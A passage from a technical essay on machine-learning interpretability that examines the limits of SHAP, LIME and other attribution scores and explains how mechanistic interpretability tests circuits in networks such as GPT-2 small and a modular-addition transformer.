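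The reading rule probably explains part of the poor results. Even in a linear model, a feature below its average gets a SHAP value with the opposite sign to its weight, and a feature exactly at its average gets zero however steeply the output depends on it. This would also explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with the average value as its baseline than with the minimum, since a feature can't lie below its minimum. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the usual reading of the scores, but weaker evidence about what a more careful analyst could learn from them.

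### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. To learn how the output would change if the applicant who earns 60,000 dollars earned 65,000 instead, the analyst can run the model with each income and leave the other details alone. This takes two queries, whereas computing SHAP scores can take hundreds and still not answer the question reliably.

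A question about a whole range of values takes more queries, but Bilodeau and colleagues can calculate how many. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether any change in a feature of up to δ shifts the output by at least ε, and knows that the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature. The analyst tries n random values in the range and calls the model sensitive if any of them shifts the output by more than ε. A model that ignores the feature never triggers this rule, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity is

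1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as the ten pixels of a small watermark, a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries at the same thresholds.

Direct querying also has limits. The analyst has to start with a question, and a model with hundreds of input features allows a great many. The answer also holds only for the change that the analyst tried. Raising an applicant's income while leaving the loan size and debts unchanged may produce a borrower who doesn't exist. The marginal definition of SHAP has the same problem. Attribution scores can still help the analyst choose which questions to ask first, provided that the analyst then checks the answers on the model.

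### Correlated features and retraining

These results concern one fixed model, but scores can also change when a developer retrains the model on the same data, especially if two input features carry nearly the same information. For example, a model that predicts repayment from income and debt-to-income ratio can rely mostly on either and be equally accurate.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about feature-importance rankings, such as those based on average absolute SHAP value. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the scores of the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. (This is unrelated to the sense of "complete" that means scores add up.) They assume that for any two correlated features, the first scores higher in some model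 and the second scores higher in another. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties. For example, a ranking that always puts income above the debt ratio is unfaithful to a model that relies more on the debt ratio.

The work is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics, but the central argument is four lines long and there was little doubt that it was correct. It is unclear how often the argument's assumption holds in practice. The researchers also misstate the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both properties.

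Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted tree models on a standard breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of tumour size, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped between training runs 48% of the time. Mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important. Instability therefore requires similar importance as well as high correlation. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, none of the three correlated pairs of features was unstable.

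Some of the measured instability came from the experiment's design, because each run also used a different test set. With a fixed test set, the share of unstable pairs in the breast cancer data fell from 37% to 23%. Neural networks were less stable than trees, with 87% of pairs unstable. Little of the networks' instability came from random sampling in KernelSHAP, because only 11% of pairs were unstable when Caraker and colleagues recalculated the scores for a single network with new background samples.

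Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found instability in 68% of them. They counted a dataset as unstable if even one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of runs, so datasets with many features qualified easily. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. The preprint gives two different figures, 32% and 60%, for the survey's power to detect instability at the 10% threshold, so its claim that the true rate is higher is hard to assess.

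The reason a lender gives for refusing an applicant can change when the model is retrained. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason under at least one of 25 retrained models. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. On the breast cancer pair, the order still flipped 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. It never flipped with averages over 50, but the study had only 50 models to draw from. An average also describes what models trained on the data tend to rely on, while a refused applicant is asking about the one model the lender used.

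*Signal or noise?* reports a similar result for neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained with different random seeds were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study gives this as a reason to doubt that the maps can be used to discover medically relevant features. The low correlation is weaker evidence that any single map is wrong about its own network, because equally accurate networks can compute different functions.

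### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on one prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant described a loan refusal for which one explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another a negative one.

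The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They did not mind that the numbers differed, because LIME reports regression coefficients and SHAP reports shares of a total. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If LIME and SHAP share three of their top five features, the feature agreement is 0.6. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

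Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed with each other across kinds of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

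Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, for example, divide the output of min(x₁, x₂) differently because their definitions differ. Agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right either, because a developer can increase it by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by making the amount of disagreement an adjustable setting in training. In simulations reported in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024), merging SHAP and LIME explanations of one model did not bring them closer to the true relationships in the data, although averaging explanations over several accurate models showed some promise.

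### Randomising the model

Since the correct explanation is usually unknown, some researchers check for a property that any useful explanation should have. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tests whether saliency maps depend on a network's weights, which contain what it has learned. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves a map almost unchanged, the map can't be showing what the network learned. For the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which changes when the weights change, so it passes the test.

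Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, and in one layer at a time. A second test, described in the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), compares the original network with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels. According to the review, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such maps can still look convincing, but an edge detector also outlines the objects in a photograph without using a trained network.

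*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the conclusions drawn from a failed test. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both Guided Backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The test's outcome thus depends on the images as well as the method. If a photograph contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

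Passing the randomisation test shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, and a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) infers too much from a pass when it finds little similarity between a new image model's maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. LIME and SHAP should pass almost automatically, because they calculate their scores from the model's outputs, which change when the weights are randomised. The three income models also have different weights, but the test would not reveal that the score of +10 means opposite things for A and B.

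### What the scores measure

Defenders of these methods can reply that the scores are correct, and that the error lies with readers who treat them as forecasts of what happens when a feature changes. Caraker and colleagues themselves say that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values and that their theorem is not a criticism of it. Ragodos and colleagues describe what SHAP estimates as situational importance, the consequence of a feature having its present value instead of its average. A score of +10 points for an income of 60,000 dollars is a share of the gap between this applicant's prediction and the baseline prediction, not a forecast of what happens at 65,000.

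The reply correctly defends the calculation, but the misreading is common. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from scores that describe only the model. Some inferred from a positive score that a product feature or service has a positive effect on customers. In simulations where the true relationship was linear and known, the sign of the score often did not match the sign of the true effect. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average improved the match but did not make it reliable.

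*Explainable AI needs formalization* gives another case in which a model uses a feature that has no statistical association with the target in the data. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps the model correct another variable. For example, a model might estimate people's body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from their weight when dressed. The weight of the clothes may be unrelated to body weight, yet SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give it a non-zero score. The paper counts this as a defect. A defender of these methods would answer that the score is right about the model, because the model does use the weight of the clothes.

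Under the marginal and single-reference definitions of SHAP, a feature that the model ignores gets a score of exactly zero, because adding it never changes the output. Apart from sampling error, a non-zero score therefore shows that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs. It does not show that the model uses the feature near the input being explained, or in which direction the feature moves the output. A zero score does not prove that the model ignores the feature, as XOR shows. Low scores deserve particular caution when they come from someone with an interest in the result, because model builders have been able to make such explanations look innocuous.

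## How does mechanistic interpretability find and test a mechanism?

SHAP cannot distinguish between networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to do so, usually by decomposing the network into units, describing what each unit does, and testing the description by intervening on the units. For example, a researcher might claim that one unit in a loan model detects large debts and that a later layer uses it to lower the predicted chance of repayment. To test this, the researcher removes the unit's activation while the model processes an application from a heavily indebted borrower. If the prediction doesn't rise, the description is wrong or incomplete.

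### Why single neurons are poor units

Many neurons, the obvious units to study, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic, and that InceptionV1, an image network, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

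A layer with two neurons and three features illustrates how this could work. Suppose the features A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning. A later layer can still measure each feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding the results. If only A is active, with a strength of 1, the measurements are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, which leaves exactly the right values. If A and B are both active with a strength of 1, however, the measurements for A and B are only 0.5.

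Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely active together. Bereska and Gavves likewise say that its benefits may outweigh the interference mainly when concepts are sparse and a nonlinear function can correct the errors. In large layers, feature directions can be almost at right angles to each other, which keeps the interference small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that superposition is not inevitable. It occurs because ordinary architectures permit it, and a different design could keep features easier to separate.

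### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In its basic form, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and f is a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which should be zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

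‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small if the features add up to the original activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is small if few features are active and their strengths are low. Researchers usually keep the directions at a fixed length, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

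The analyst chooses λ and the number of features, and both affect what the autoencoder finds. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. For a single feature with a true strength of 1 and an estimated strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many extracted features respond to a much narrower range of things than single neurons do, and some of them causally influence the model's behaviour. But the autoencoder that extracts them is trained only to reconstruct the model's activations using few features at a time, so a feature need not match a human concept or a variable that the model's later layers use. Explanations based on these features also miss any part of the activations that the autoencoder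 fails to reconstruct.

Researchers describe a unit (a neuron, an extracted feature or an attention head) by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, the tokens it attends to and the logits it raises. These observations are correlational, so they only suggest what the unit does.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a description causally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model three times:

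1. On the clean prompt, saving all the activations.
2. On the corrupted prompt.
3. On the corrupted prompt again, but with one activation replaced by its saved value from the clean run.

The outcome measure is the logit difference LD, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A common way to normalise the effect is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. Researchers often prefer logits to probabilities because most effects of patching add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

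Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse shows whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the answer requires two components together, like the inputs to an AND gate, restoring either one alone does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one destroys it. If either component is enough, as with an OR gate, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one has no effect.

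Researchers can also remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation), or its value on another prompt (resample ablation, a form of patching). Mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies between prompts. For example, if a head always signals that a name comes next, mean ablation preserves that signal, but zero ablation deletes it.

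### How a small network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave one of the most complete accounts of how a trained network works. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. A lookup table of all the sums would give the same answers, so the researchers could not identify the network's method from its outputs alone.

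The network places each number at a point on a circle and adds by rotating. It does this for several frequencies k at once, with wₖ = 2πk/113:

1. The embedding represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wₖa and wₖb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them with trigonometric identities, such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights use another identity to calculate cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).
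4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies. It is highest at the correct answer, where every cosine equals 1.

The network Nanda and colleagues examined used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, the correct answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. When all five frequencies are weighted equally, the cosines add up to about 1.4 for that wrong answer and 5 for the correct one.

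The evidence for this account came from three sources. The first was the network's weights. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the embedding used only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any significant extent, and later parts of the network used five of those six. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weights that connect the MLP neurons to the logits with an error under 0.55% of those weights' overall size.

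Nanda and colleagues measured the MLP layer's activations along the same ten directions. The sines and cosines of wₖ(a + b) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. They also approximated the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons well, using a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

The third source of evidence was ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else lowered its loss (a measure of error) on the test pairs by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. This last test is unusually strict because it checks the explanation against the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

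The mechanism also helped to explain grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has memorised its training data. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at different points in training when it used only the five frequencies. These results began to improve before the ordinary test results did. The rotation method had formed gradually, and the sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. However, the researchers could not predict when the improvement would occur.

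*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock algorithm and finds that networks with a similar structure often use another, the Pizza algorithm, which works from the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Small changes in a network's width or use of attention can switch it from one algorithm to the other, and many networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

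A poor choice of units can also hide a simple mechanism. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the networks with the wrong Fourier transform. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and they show that the network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1.

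### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averages 3.56 across all prompts.

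One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that roughly does this:

| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | the word after the first "John" | copies information about "John" to that position |
| Duplicate token | the second "John" | attends to the first "John" and signals the repetition |
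| Induction | the second "John" | produces a similar signal with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | the last word | makes the name movers avoid "John" |
| Name mover | the last word | attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | the last word | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | the last word | copies the name if the name movers stop working |

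Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. The replacement values came from similar sentences with three unrelated names and no repeats, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Patching the direct route to the logits showed that three heads pushed the output strongly towards the correct name and two pushed it away. On average, 59% of the three heads' attention went to that name, and the researchers suspected that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. When they simulated a head attending fully to a given name, the head put that name among the top five logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

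They then asked what directs the name movers to "Mary". Path patching identified four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, and without their normal output the name movers attended more to "John". Another round of path patching led to the duplicate token and induction heads, which mainly supply the S-inhibition heads with the position where the repeated name first occurred. Changing this position information in the S-inhibition heads' output lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the heads themselves. Changing only the name information had less than 8% of that effect.

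When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. A researcher who relied on that ablation alone would wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) is the same average when mean ablation disables every head outside the circuit C.

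- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should react alike when both lose the same heads.
- Minimality requires every head v to matter in some situation. For each v there should be a set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

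Completeness is necessary because a faithful circuit can miss redundant parts. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. An explanation that includes only the first circuit is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model still works because it has the second circuit.

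The IOI circuit passed the completeness test for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit, with a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but it did worse on the easier completeness tests. A high faithfulness score is therefore not enough to choose between circuits.

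Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a successful prediction. If the model detects repeated names, repeating the correct name as well should confuse it. When they inserted a short sentence about Mary before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

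Wang and colleagues did not explain the MLP layers, but the model fails at the task without the MLP layers after the first. Later work also casts doubt on how general the circuit is. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when transplanted from another prompt, usually change the model's answer to that prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads. At the same threshold, five models that had the same architecture and differed from each other only in their random seed needed two. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. At a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

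### Agreement in outputs and in internal steps

The 87% score measures what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, because it compares only outputs. Wang and colleagues disabled most of the heads before measuring those outputs, so the score provides some evidence about where in the model the computation happens. It does not test what each head does, and would still be 87% if they had swapped the labels "induction" and "S-inhibition". The evidence for the labels comes from separate experiments on attention, copying and position.

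Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with formulas that predict a particular activation for every pair of inputs. This brought them much closer to explanatory faithfulness, which also covers the intermediate activations. Researchers have no comparable formulas for most heads in the IOI circuit.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the IOI circuit's faithfulness with other reasonable methods. Ablating individual connections between heads, instead of whole heads as Wang and colleagues had done, gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did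 ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Miller and colleagues also found that no two of seven earlier circuit studies used the same methods.

The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 288%, because the second prompt scores 500%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which hides such differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

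*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of how zero ablation can mislead. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed important for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference for the correct answer depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

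### Several mechanisms for one network

Even with the method of testing fixed, more than one explanation can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for example:

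- (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)
- (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

Both formulas give the same outputs but use different intermediate values. On the input (1, 1), the intermediate gates of the first formula, x₁ OR x₂ and x₁ AND x₂, both output 1, while those of the second formula both output 0.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and then for logic gates that fit the neurons in each circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each. They then worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that implement them. To test each place, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and required the outputs to agree every time. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 places.

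Some of this ambiguity comes from describing continuous activations as yes-or-no gates. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" concludes that the neuron computes OR, and one who sets the threshold at 1.5 concludes that it computes AND. Describing the neuron as adding its inputs is more accurate than either, but the search was limited to gates. This doesn't explain why so many different circuits could each compute XOR on their own.

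As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models have far more neurons than these networks and also learn far more tasks, so these experiments do not show which effect would be stronger in them.

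There is some evidence of the problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines how circuit evidence changes under different defensible analyses. However, it finds that its alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

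A group of neurons can be enough to change a model's answer without being the only group that can. Yavuz tested every subset of his neuron groups on questions that require two facts, in three models with one to two billion parameters. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, had changed a larger model's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons they had selected from an attribution graph. Yavuz produced the same change by patching 12 neurons with activations from a question whose answer is "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, four of the 12 were enough. Among the questions where patching the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

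### Replies to non-uniqueness

One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. If two descriptions both correctly predict what happens when an engineer changes the network, the engineer can use either. This is reasonable for many practical purposes, but it means giving up the claim to have found *the* algorithm, which researchers often make.

Other researchers would choose the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they argue that using one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two equally small explanations that are mirror images, so no rule that treats mirror images alike can choose between them. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in stricter tests that would require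 an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify every component it leaves out.

Researchers can also make narrower claims, such as "at least one set of three heads carries the answer", which remains true if ten such sets exist. He et al. tested claims of this kind in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they registered the claim and the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits at their chosen error level, and 89% of the tests stayed within the predicted range. The results show that experiments can settle claims about a network's internals, but these claims describe much less than a full account of an algorithm would.

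Testing an explanation on new inputs guards against explanations that fit only the examples used to find them. The prompts with a repeated "Mary" are one such test. But a test on new inputs is useful only if rival explanations predict different results. The 12 neurons that Yavuz found for capital cities passed a test on new questions, because setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 24%. The test could not reveal the mistake because the neurons were nearly constant on the new questions too.

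Networks with known mechanisms allow a more direct check. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Miller and colleagues used two Tracr networks to re-examine three automatic methods for finding circuits, which had appeared to miss some of the correct connections. In one network, the missing connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information and makes the connection look essential, but resample ablation leaves it intact. The list of correct connections was based on zero ablation, while the three methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods recovered the correct circuits perfectly. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so success on them doesn't guarantee success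 on a language model.

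## Are attributions local and mechanistic explanations global?

A circuit that passes every test on one set of prompts can fail on another, so researchers have to establish the scope of a mechanistic finding separately from its accuracy. They have to do the same for attribution scores. The usual contrast between local attribution and global mechanistic interpretability describes some common uses of the methods but does not hold in general.

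### How local are LIME and SHAP?

LIME is local by design, but the analyst chooses the width of the neighbourhood, and the explanation can change with that choice. In model B of the income example, the predicted chance of repayment rises between incomes of 40,000 and 55,000 dollars and then falls. For an applicant who earns 60,000, a linear fit to incomes between 55,000 and 65,000 slopes down by one percentage point per 1,000 dollars. A fit that gives equal weight to all incomes between 40,000 and 65,000 slopes up by about 0.3 points. Each fit is the best straight line for its range, so a LIME explanation means little unless the analyst reports the width of the neighbourhood.

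SHAP also explains the output on one input, but its baseline may be far from that input, and the impossibility theorem relies on this weakness. If an applicant earns 60,000 dollars, the SHAP score for income is exact for that applicant and the chosen baseline, but it implies nothing about an applicant who earns 61,000.

### Turning local scores into global ones

Analysts have several ways to describe a whole model with local scores. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing the user a few representative cases. They run LIME on every input in a dataset and put the absolute coefficients in a table W, with one row per input and one column per feature. The importance of feature j is

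Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The software then chooses B cases whose explanations together cover the features with the greatest total importance, counting each feature once however many cases use it. This rule prevents the user from seeing five newsgroup posts whose classifications all depend on the word "Posting". Finding the best set is too slow, so the software adds one case at a time, always the one that increases the coverage most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The result is still a handful of local explanations, and the user has to generalise from them.

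In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020) present an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for tree-based models without going through every subset of features, which makes it practical to explain every case. Analysts can then average each feature's absolute SHAP values over the dataset. Lundberg and colleagues also recommend plotting the individual values, because a feature that matters greatly for a few people can have a low average.

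Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define a global score directly. Their method, SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), uses the Shapley formula but changes what the features share out:

v(S) = (average error with no features known) − (average error with only the features in S known)

SAGE scores add up to the total reduction in error that the model achieves by using its inputs. Calculating them therefore requires the correct answers as well as the model's outputs. If a model relies heavily on a feature that is useless for prediction, the feature can have a large average SHAP value but a SAGE score of zero or less.

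### What an average can hide

Suppose two models predict an applicant's chance of repaying a loan, based only on whether the applicant has a mortgage and whether they are self-employed. All four combinations are equally common, and the average prediction is 70% for both models.

| Applicant | Model D: output | Model D: SHAP for mortgage | Model E: output | Model E: SHAP for mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
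| Employed, mortgage | 80% | +5 | 75% | +5 |
| Self-employed, mortgage | 60% | −5 | 75% | +5 |
| Employed, no mortgage | 60% | −5 | 65% | −5 |
| Self-employed, no mortgage | 80% | +5 | 65% | −5 |
| Average absolute value | | 5 | | 5 |

In model D, a mortgage raises the prediction by 20 points for employed applicants and lowers it by 20 for self-employed ones. In model E, it raises the prediction by 10 points for everyone. The average absolute SHAP value for the mortgage feature is 5 in both models. Averaging the signed values doesn't distinguish the models either, because when features are independent, each feature's signed SHAP values average zero over the background population in any model.

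SAGE distinguishes the models in this case. If the predictions equal the true repayment rates and the error is the squared error, the mortgage scores 0.005 in model D and 0.0025 in model E. However, neither score shows that the effect reverses between groups. An analyst can see the reversal by averaging the SHAP values of mortgage holders separately for employed and self-employed applicants, but has to think of splitting the data that way.

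### One prompt: attribution graphs

Mechanistic findings can apply to one prompt, to a range of prompts that pose the same task, or to all inputs. Some of the most detailed work on large language models covers a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show the internal features active on one prompt and how they affect each other and the output. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

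They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of an MLP layer from the activations that enter it, instead of reproducing those activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

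ŷˡ = Σ over k ≤ l of W_dec^(k→l) aᵏ

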